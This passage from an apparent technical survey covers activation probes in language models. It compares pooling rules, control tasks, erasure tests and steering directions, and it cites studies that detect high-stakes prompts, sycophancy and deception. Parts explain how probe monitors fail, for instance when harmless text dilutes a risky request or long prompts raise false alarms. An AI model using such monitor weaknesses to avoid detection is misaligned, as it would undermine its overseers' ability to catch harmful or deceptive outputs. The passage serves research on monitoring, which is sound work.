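On shorter texts, the pooling rules that failed for Gemini can work best. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. They trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, using artificial examples of roughly 20 to 200 words, and tested them on six other datasets. No text was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

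Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best. Attention had the highest average on the development datasets, and softmax was slightly ahead on the final test sets, where both averaged an AUROC above 0.91. Using only the last token consistently gave poor results. The maximum and the rolling mean were competitive on only one dataset, of conversations between doctors and patients.

The team's explanation is that one word is seldom enough to tell whether a situation is high-stakes. "Emergency" is a strong hint, but one harmless prompt mentioned leaving a building through the emergency doors to collect a food delivery. Even the attention probe misclassified this prompt, though it classified it correctly when the team removed the word. Taking the maximum over tokens is more sensitive to such words because the rest of the text cannot offset them.

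These results don't contradict the Gemini study. In the worked example above, the attention rule still gives a text of 4,000 tokens a score of about 2.8, well above zero. But McKenzie's team had already seen signs of dilution, finding that a high-stakes request could score lower when it followed a harmless one in the same prompt.

A replication on a smaller model supports pooling over every token. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes on the same high-stakes examples with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on real conversations. Logistic regression scored 0.774 on the mean activation and about 0.69 on the last token's, while attention pooling scored 0.755. McKenzie's attention probe reached roughly 0.96 on the same test set, well above all three, so the model may matter more here than the pooling method.

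### When the evidence comes at the end

Bajwa and Poesio got the opposite ranking for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In their examples, a user states a belief, such as the wrong country for a city, and the assistant replies in one sentence. Sycophantic and honest replies begin with the same words and usually differ only in the last word. On sums, which were not in the training data, the last-token probe scored highest, at 0.879, and the two probes that used a mean scored lowest.

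Averaging over a reply of about a dozen tokens dilutes the difference between the two kinds of reply, because the words before the answer are the same in both and make up most of the average. Attention pooling avoided much of this problem by learning how much weight to give each token. In one example, it put 38 per cent of its weight on the token that repeated the user's claim.

The last token also suits questions about a finished piece of reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the activation just before the final answer to predict whether a model's answer to a maths problem was correct. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, this gave an AUROC of 0.894 on competition problems unlike the training ones, compared with 0.752 when using the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. By that position the model has usually finished its working, so earlier tokens may add little.

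Researchers can make the last token useful by adding a question after the text. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, did this to find sentences about environmental, social and governance matters in company reports and news. Most of their prompts contain a sentence, a question about whether it discusses the topic, and a final cue such as "Final answer:". The model would then begin its answer from the last token.

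When a question follows the text, the accuracy of a last-token probe depends on how the question is worded. Hazenoot and colleagues tried seven wordings for the governance topic on three models. Accuracy differed between the best and worst wording by 3.2 to 4.8 percentage points for the last-token probe and by 0.6 to 2.4 points for the mean-pooled probe. When no question follows the text, the last token may be only a full stop or a chat marker, and the model has not necessarily gathered the relevant information there.

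### Presence or amount

In the same study, the last token gave the best environmental result, and the maximum gave the best social and governance results. The top environmental score was 95.1 per cent, against 95.0 for the maximum on the same model, and the maximum was slightly ahead in two of the four models. On social topics, the maximum was best in all four models, by 0.7 to 1.9 points over the last token.

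The maximum may have done well because a sentence counts as social if any part of it concerns how people are treated, so one phrase can be enough. The texts were also single sentences, which left few chances for a stray token to cause a false alarm. Hazenoot's team pooled the activations before scoring them, so these results are not evidence about scoring each token and then taking the maximum, which is the method the false-alarm calculation applies to.

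The ranking changes if the aim is to measure how much of a text concerns a topic. The team built paragraphs of ten sentences, with zero to ten of them about the topic, and compared each probe's score with the number of relevant sentences. The rank correlation was 0.82 to 0.93 for the mean, and 0.61 to 0.89 for the rule that had been most accurate on single sentences, usually the last token or the maximum.

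The dilution formula gives a mean score of $9p - 1$ in the worked example, where $p$ is now the share of tokens that score +8. The mean rises steadily with that share, which makes it suitable for measuring how much of a text is relevant, although the same property is a fault in an alarm. The maximum token score can't measure quantity this way because it is the same whether one sentence is relevant or all ten are.

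### Which tokens to include

Before choosing a pooling rule, researchers have to decide which tokens to pool. Bajwa and Poesio found that 53 per cent of the tokens in their high-stakes training texts were chat markers, such as the one that opens a user's turn. They removed these markers before pooling because the markers are identical in risky and harmless texts, so including them roughly halves any difference between the mean activations of the two. McKenzie's probes included the markers, which is another reason to be careful when comparing the two studies.

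The case for leaving out attention sinks is stronger, because their massive activations distort a mean. Covariance pooling makes the distortion worse because it multiplies these activations together.

Pooling over tokens that reveal the label can make a probe's task too easy. To train a deception probe, Bajwa and Poesio used pairs of prompts in which the system prompt told the model to be either honest or deceptive. Pooling over those instructions would have let the probe just detect the word "deceptive", so they pooled only over the assistant's reply, which was identical in both versions. The activations still differed because the reply's tokens can attend to the instructions. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on a test set built in the same way, but the best score was 0.706 on another where the honest and deceptive replies differed in wording.

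### The rule used in training

A probe can use one rule while it trains and another when it is applied, and the combination affects the result. Kramár and colleagues applied MultiMax to the long prompts with three sets of trained weights:

| Rule during training | Rule during testing | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | MultiMax | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
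| Rolling attention | MultiMax | 1.7% | 1.9% |

The rule at test time was the same, yet false alarms varied by a factor of more than 20. This is probably because an attention probe can give a harmless token a high value during training without being penalised, as long as that token gets little weight. MultiMax does not use the weights, so these high values then affect the result. Training with a maximum or a rolling window penalises high values wherever they occur.

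The figures also depend on chance, because each row is the best of 100 training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The probes tested with MultiMax varied more between runs than most others. A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.1 per cent of the harmless long prompts. Each extra head adds another maximum to the sum, and a different stray token can set off each one.

The best pooling rule also depends on the amount of training data. In McKenzie's experiments, the mean was best when there were few training examples, and attention and softmax overtook it only with more. Attention probably needs more examples because it has a second vector that must be learned. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe will be used clearly improved the probes, whereas the differences between attention, softmax and the mean were small.

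Attention is a good default when the training and test texts are alike. Kramár's team compared its pooling rules using Gemma 2 9B on a dozen ordinary classification tasks, with no change between training and test data. Attention had a median AUROC of 0.975 and MultiMax 0.969. MultiMax's advantage on long prompts therefore comes from the change in length, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

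### Scores that are meant as probabilities

Two pooling rules can rank texts equally well and still differ in how far their scores can be trusted as probabilities. AUROC doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on the ranking. Sarfati and colleagues probed a model trained to forecast news events, to estimate whether each forecast would turn out to be correct. Attention and covariance pooling separated right from wrong forecasts about equally well, but the attention probes were persistently overconfident.

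The team chose a covariance probe on layer 21. Its probabilities differed from the actual share of correct forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points for the confidence the model expressed in words. The two methods ranked forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758.

For GLM-4.7-Flash, the team's main probe used mean pooling rather than covariance pooling, although a covariance probe on another layer ranked forecasts better (0.790 against 0.768). For GLM-4.5-Air, the main probe used attention pooling. With 36 layers and three pooling rules, the first model alone has 108 combinations, before counting different positions in the reasoning. Some of these preferences may therefore be due to chance, as with the choice of layers, and they are weak evidence that any one model needs a particular rule.

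### Scoring a text while the model reads it

None of these rules requires the software to store every activation. A mean needs only a running total and a count, a maximum needs the highest score so far, and a rolling window of ten also needs the last ten scores. Attention can use a running softmax, as FlashAttention does. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two numbers per head, the current average $A_n$ and the total $Z_n$ of the exponentials so far:

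$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{e^{q \cdot y_{n+1}}}{Z_{n+1}}\left(v \cdot y_{n+1} - A_n\right).$$

In this update, each new token moves the average less as $Z_n$ grows, so the earlier tokens in a long text dilute the effect of a passage near the end.

If a monitor can interrupt the model partway through a text, it matters how each pooling rule's score changes as tokens are added. A maximum can't fall, so a text that crosses the threshold stays flagged, whereas a mean or an attention score can cross it and later fall back. The last-token score can change completely with every token, and a probe trained on the ends of texts may give meaningless scores in the middle. Kramár's team tested only complete prompts, so its error rates don't measure how well any rule would work on a text that is still being generated.

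Whichever pooling rule they choose, researchers need test texts as long as those the probe will be used on. They also need many harmless texts, because a probe is useful as an alarm only if it very rarely flags them. In the Gemini study, the probe using ordinary attention flagged none of the 812 harmless long prompts, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 0.4 per cent, or nearly 4,000 per million harmless prompts.

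## What does an accurate probe show about the model?

A probe that catches most risky texts and rarely flags harmless ones is useful however it works. Researchers who want to learn about the model itself need to know why the probe succeeds. They might want to make any of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The information is decodable | A classifier can tell true from false statements by their activations | Accuracy on new texts, compared with a classifier that reads only the text |
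| The model represents it in the form the probe assumes | Truth lies along one direction in layer 14 | A simple probe is enough, learns from few examples, and also works on other kinds of text |
| The model uses it | The model's answers depend on that information | Changing it in the activations alters the answers more than a random change of the same size |

A probe's accuracy alone shows little about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Such a probe could also learn these tasks from a plain copy of the text.

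### Random labels and description length

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by memorising. Their probes sorted words into nouns, verbs and other classes, using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random class, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its class. Selectivity is the accuracy on real labels minus the accuracy on random ones:

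| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real labels but far better at memorising. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

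Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. One version works like this:

1. Send the labels of the first 0.1 per cent of examples without a probe. With $K$ possible labels, each costs $\log_2 K$ bits.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next portion. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.
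3. Repeat with larger portions until all labels are sent, and add up the bits.

Call the portions $D_1, \dots, D_m$, where each example pairs an activation $x$ with its label $y$. If $q_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability from the probe trained on everything before $D_i$, and $|D_1|$ is the number of labels in the first portion, the total is

$$L = |D_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{i=2}^{m}\, \sum_{(x,y) \in D_i} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_i(y \mid x)}.$$

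The total code length is short when a probe learns the labels from few examples. In ELMo's input layer, a probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3 per cent) than on real ones (93.7 per cent), but encoding the real labels took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302. In the next layer, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. Without the activations, the labels would take about 5,100 kilobits.

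Studies of larger models still often use random labels, but selectivity is hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so selectivity also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two grammatical properties throughout a model's training, because those properties depend on context and recognising the word was easier than predicting them. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so a negative value doesn't mean that the model has learned no grammar.

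Random labels are more useful when they are designed to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate successful from failed reasoning states. Some token positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. The study therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than those trained on the shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5 7B.

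*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, argues that control tasks are unnecessary if no test word appears in the training data. This rules out memorisation of the test words, but a probe could still use a word's length, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

Testing on new examples exposes many bad probes. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed on test data. Researchers have tested description length much less on large models, although nothing in the method limits it to small ones.

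### Erasing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased it and checked whether the model's predictions got worse. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property and removed the directions it used. For a direction $\hat w$ of length 1, this means replacing each activation $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

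They repeated this until no linear classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions. The figures are for BERT with all words visible, when it normally predicts the right word 94 per cent of the time:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after erasing it | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
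| Word class (12 classes) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |

BERT's last layer seems to use parts of speech but not phrase starts, although probes could predict both from its activations. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much erasing the property reduced the model's performance (a rank correlation of 0.085).

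The result for grammatical relations is harder to interpret because the method removed 738 directions from vectors of 768 numbers. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that, for two of three properties, removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones.

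They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's mean activation and the mean of all the others. LEACE uses a formula that provably removes all linear information about the labels. Erasing grammatical relations with these methods lowered word accuracy to 79 and 87 per cent, while random removal left it at about 94. BERT therefore uses this information, but removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points rather than 87.

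Removing only one direction can have the opposite problem of leaving the information in place. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a simple example in which an activation stores the same yes-or-no answer twice, as (1, 1) or (0, 0), and a probe reads the first number. Setting that number to zero disables the probe, but the second number still holds the answer. When Jiang removed the probe's direction from models that tracked brackets or counted bits, a newly trained probe was as accurate as the original in every case checked.

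Jiang next removed directions until no linear probe did better than guessing. Two pretrained models then lost 71 and 89 per cent of their accuracy on the task, while removing random directions reduced accuracy by under 3 per cent. In one model, removing a single direction had reduced it by only 0.02 per cent. The largest model had 410 million parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones, but the same check takes only one extra probe.

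Jiang's results weaken many claims that a model does not use the information a probe detects. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe could detect falsehoods in the activations of Minerva-7B. Ablating the probe's direction changed the output in only three cases, no more than ablating an unrelated token's direction did. As with Walsh and Barkett's test on gambling, the model may have used the same information along other directions.

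The result can also depend on the kind of intervention. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that removing the direction for nesting depth from the residual stream had no effect on the harder test sets, but interventions on queries and keys indicated that such directions help determine where the next layer attends.

### The best probe and the best steering direction

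Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its residual stream, and they often use a probe's weights as that direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested whether the direction that best detects a concept also best changes behaviour. It used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at one layer slightly before the middle of each model. It tested truthfulness with 5,882 true and false answers to 817 questions, and sentiment with 2,000 Yelp reviews.

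They calculated the directions instead of training probes. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the mean activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within the classes, which describes how examples of the same class differ. Each direction is

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu.$$

A very large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, while a smaller one gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot within a class. Suppose the class means differ by 1 in each of two independent, normally distributed dimensions, with variances of 9 and 1. The mean difference is (1, 1), which classifies with an AUROC of 0.67. With $\lambda = 0$, the direction is proportional to (1/9, 1) and the AUROC is 0.77, because it gives little weight to the noisy dimension. But steering along this second direction would hardly change the noisy dimension, which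 may affect the model's computation just as much as the other one.

Sadeghi and Becker steered from the last token of the prompt onwards. To make the comparison fair, they measured every direction at a strength that changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness, the steering effect was how much more likely the true answer became relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the shift towards positive words after "Overall, the experience was".

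The best probe and the best steering direction differed in all six combinations of model and concept. Probing worked best when $\lambda$ was about one to three times the average variance within a class, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference.

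For truthfulness, the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference when the probe used up to 120 words of each review and the steering prompt contained only 24. When both used the same short text, the effect of the direction with $\lambda$ equal to the average variance fell from 76–100 to 22–54 per cent of the mean difference's effect.

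The pair also tested six directions at each of ten depths. In 55 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, no direction was within one standard error of the best at both probing and steering. The same direction outperformed all the others at both tasks in only one combination, at an early Llama layer where the mean difference had no steering effect.

Despite the mismatch, the models may still use the information that the probes detect. Under the study's assumptions, multiplying the ideal probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the mean difference, so both directions can describe the same concept. The probe's weights filter out noise, and the mean difference shows how the activations change with the concept.

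The study covers single directions in three modestly sized models, and a shift in the odds between answers doesn't always change the answer. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B for deception and high-stakes conversations. Logistic regression was better at detecting them, while the mean difference was better for steering. They found the reverse for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

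Sadeghi and Becker also compared ways of reading a text. These are the AUROCs for the last token and the differences when they used another rule:

| Concept | Last token | Maximum over tokens | Mean over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.957 to 0.969 | 0.051 to 0.101 lower | 0.007 to 0.016 lower |
| Sentiment | 0.968 to 0.983 | 0.043 to 0.078 lower | 0.006 to 0.015 higher |

The gains for sentiment were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test was also biased against the maximum, because it applied a direction computed from last tokens to every token, whereas the direction for the mean was recomputed from averaged activations.

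### Topic words, formats and labels

A probe can also be accurate because it detects something that merely correlates with the property. If most of the risky texts in a dataset concern medicine, a probe for risk may detect only medical words. A common check is to train a classifier on weighted word counts instead of activations.

Word counts sometimes do almost as well as a probe. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that word counts detected sycophantic replies from Gemma 3 12B with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.97 on two datasets, and that the probe's AUROCs were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found a larger gap on sentiment, where word counts scored 0.83 and a probe scored 0.97. Word counts miss the meaning of phrases like "not bad". McKenzie and colleagues also found that their attention probe for high-stakes conversations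 did much better than word counts on new datasets.

The baseline has to use the same text as the model. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that its probes slightly outperformed a text baseline before the model reasoned and substantially outperformed it afterwards. But the baseline used only the prompt, so some of the later gain could come from words in the written reasoning.

Formatting can also reveal the label. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature active mainly on full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space.

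The labels used to train a probe often describe the text rather than the model's state. For example, a probe that detects a reviewer's opinion of a restaurant doesn't show that the model has formed an opinion of its own. Researchers can instead take labels from the model's behaviour, but these can also be misleading.

Sadeghi and Becker tried this for a third concept, "unknown". They asked each model 4,000 trivia questions and labelled a question unknown if none of six attempts was right. For 68 to 92 per cent of these questions, the model had declined to answer, so the direction mostly separated questions it would decline from those it would get right. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline 18 to 44 percentage points more often where they had given inconsistent wrong answers, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had repeated the same wrong answer. The probe separated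 these two kinds of error no better than the spread of the model's probabilities for its first answer token did.

### Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Many sparse autoencoder features have readable labels, so a probe built on a few of them might be easier to check and less likely to rely on chance patterns. Kantamneni's team tested such probes on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They chose the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

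The team tested whether adding feature probes to the available methods helps researchers who pick the best method on validation data. With plenty of balanced training data, researchers would have picked the feature probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Feature probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when examples were scarce or the classes unbalanced. When some labels were deliberately wrong, they did no better than plain logistic regression.

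How often feature probes beat plain probes depends heavily on the comparison. When both used only last-token activations, feature probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. When feature probes could take each feature's maximum over all tokens while plain probes still used only the last token, they won on 19.6 per cent. Adding a plain attention probe to the comparison reduced this to 8.7 per cent. Jack Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that feature probes did better on safety datasets, but Kantamneni's team notes that Gallifant's team compared pooled features with plain probes on a single token.

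Feature probes also often did worse than plain ones when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, it scored 0.64 and was not active on the French phrase at all, so the label described a broader concept than the feature detected.

The labels did make the full-stop problem easier to notice. But the team also found it with a plain probe, by running the probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it scored highest. Features are therefore convenient for inspecting a dataset, but this study gives little reason to prefer them as inputs to a probe.

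### Why pooling makes the problem worse

Sarfati and colleagues write that pooling recovers information that no single position retains. This helps prediction but makes a probe harder to interpret.

If each token in a text gives a very weak hint about the topic (an AUROC of 0.53), and the hints are independent and normally distributed, their mean over 1,000 tokens reaches an AUROC of 0.99. Real tokens are not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a pooled probe can still be highly accurate when no position contains more than a faint hint. If the topic correlates with the label, the probe may seem to detect a judgement that the model never computed at any position.

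The mean activation also roughly reflects how often each word appears in the text. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the mean includes the average of the tokens' starting vectors, unless later layers cancel them. A probe trained on the mean can therefore learn much the same topic words as a text-only classifier. Training the same kind of probe on the averaged starting vectors alone would show how much of the accuracy they explain.

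Researchers also can't tell from a pooled score where to intervene. To argue that the model forms a judgement, they need to find positions where a probe can detect it and show that changing the activations there changes the output.

### A test protocol

Four tests cover most of these problems:

1. Compare the probe with the best classifier that never sees the activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy. Its baselines include always guessing the most common label, word counts, and features such as a question's length and whether it contains a year. The probe's layer should come from separate validation data. If the label concerns the model's answer, the model's output probabilities are another baseline.
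2. Shuffle the training labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this while leaving the activations and test labels unchanged. The resulting scores show how well a probe can do by luck. Shuffling only within each topic, format or token position shows how far a probe could get by recognising that group.
3. Test on texts that differ from the training texts. The same study leaves out entire types of scenario during training. It is also useful to break suspected shortcuts on purpose, for example by making human and ChatGPT texts end in the same way.
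4. Intervene on the activations. Erase the property with mean projection or LEACE, and train a new probe to confirm that it is gone. Then compare the effect on the model's behaviour with that of removing the same number of random directions. For steering, try the mean difference as well as the probe's weights.

If the erasure changes the behaviour much more than random removal does, the model uses the property or something closely tied to it. If the behaviour stays the same even though a new probe can't recover the property, the behaviour doesn't depend on the property being in linear form at that layer and those positions. The model may still represent the property non-linearly, or have used it in an earlier layer.
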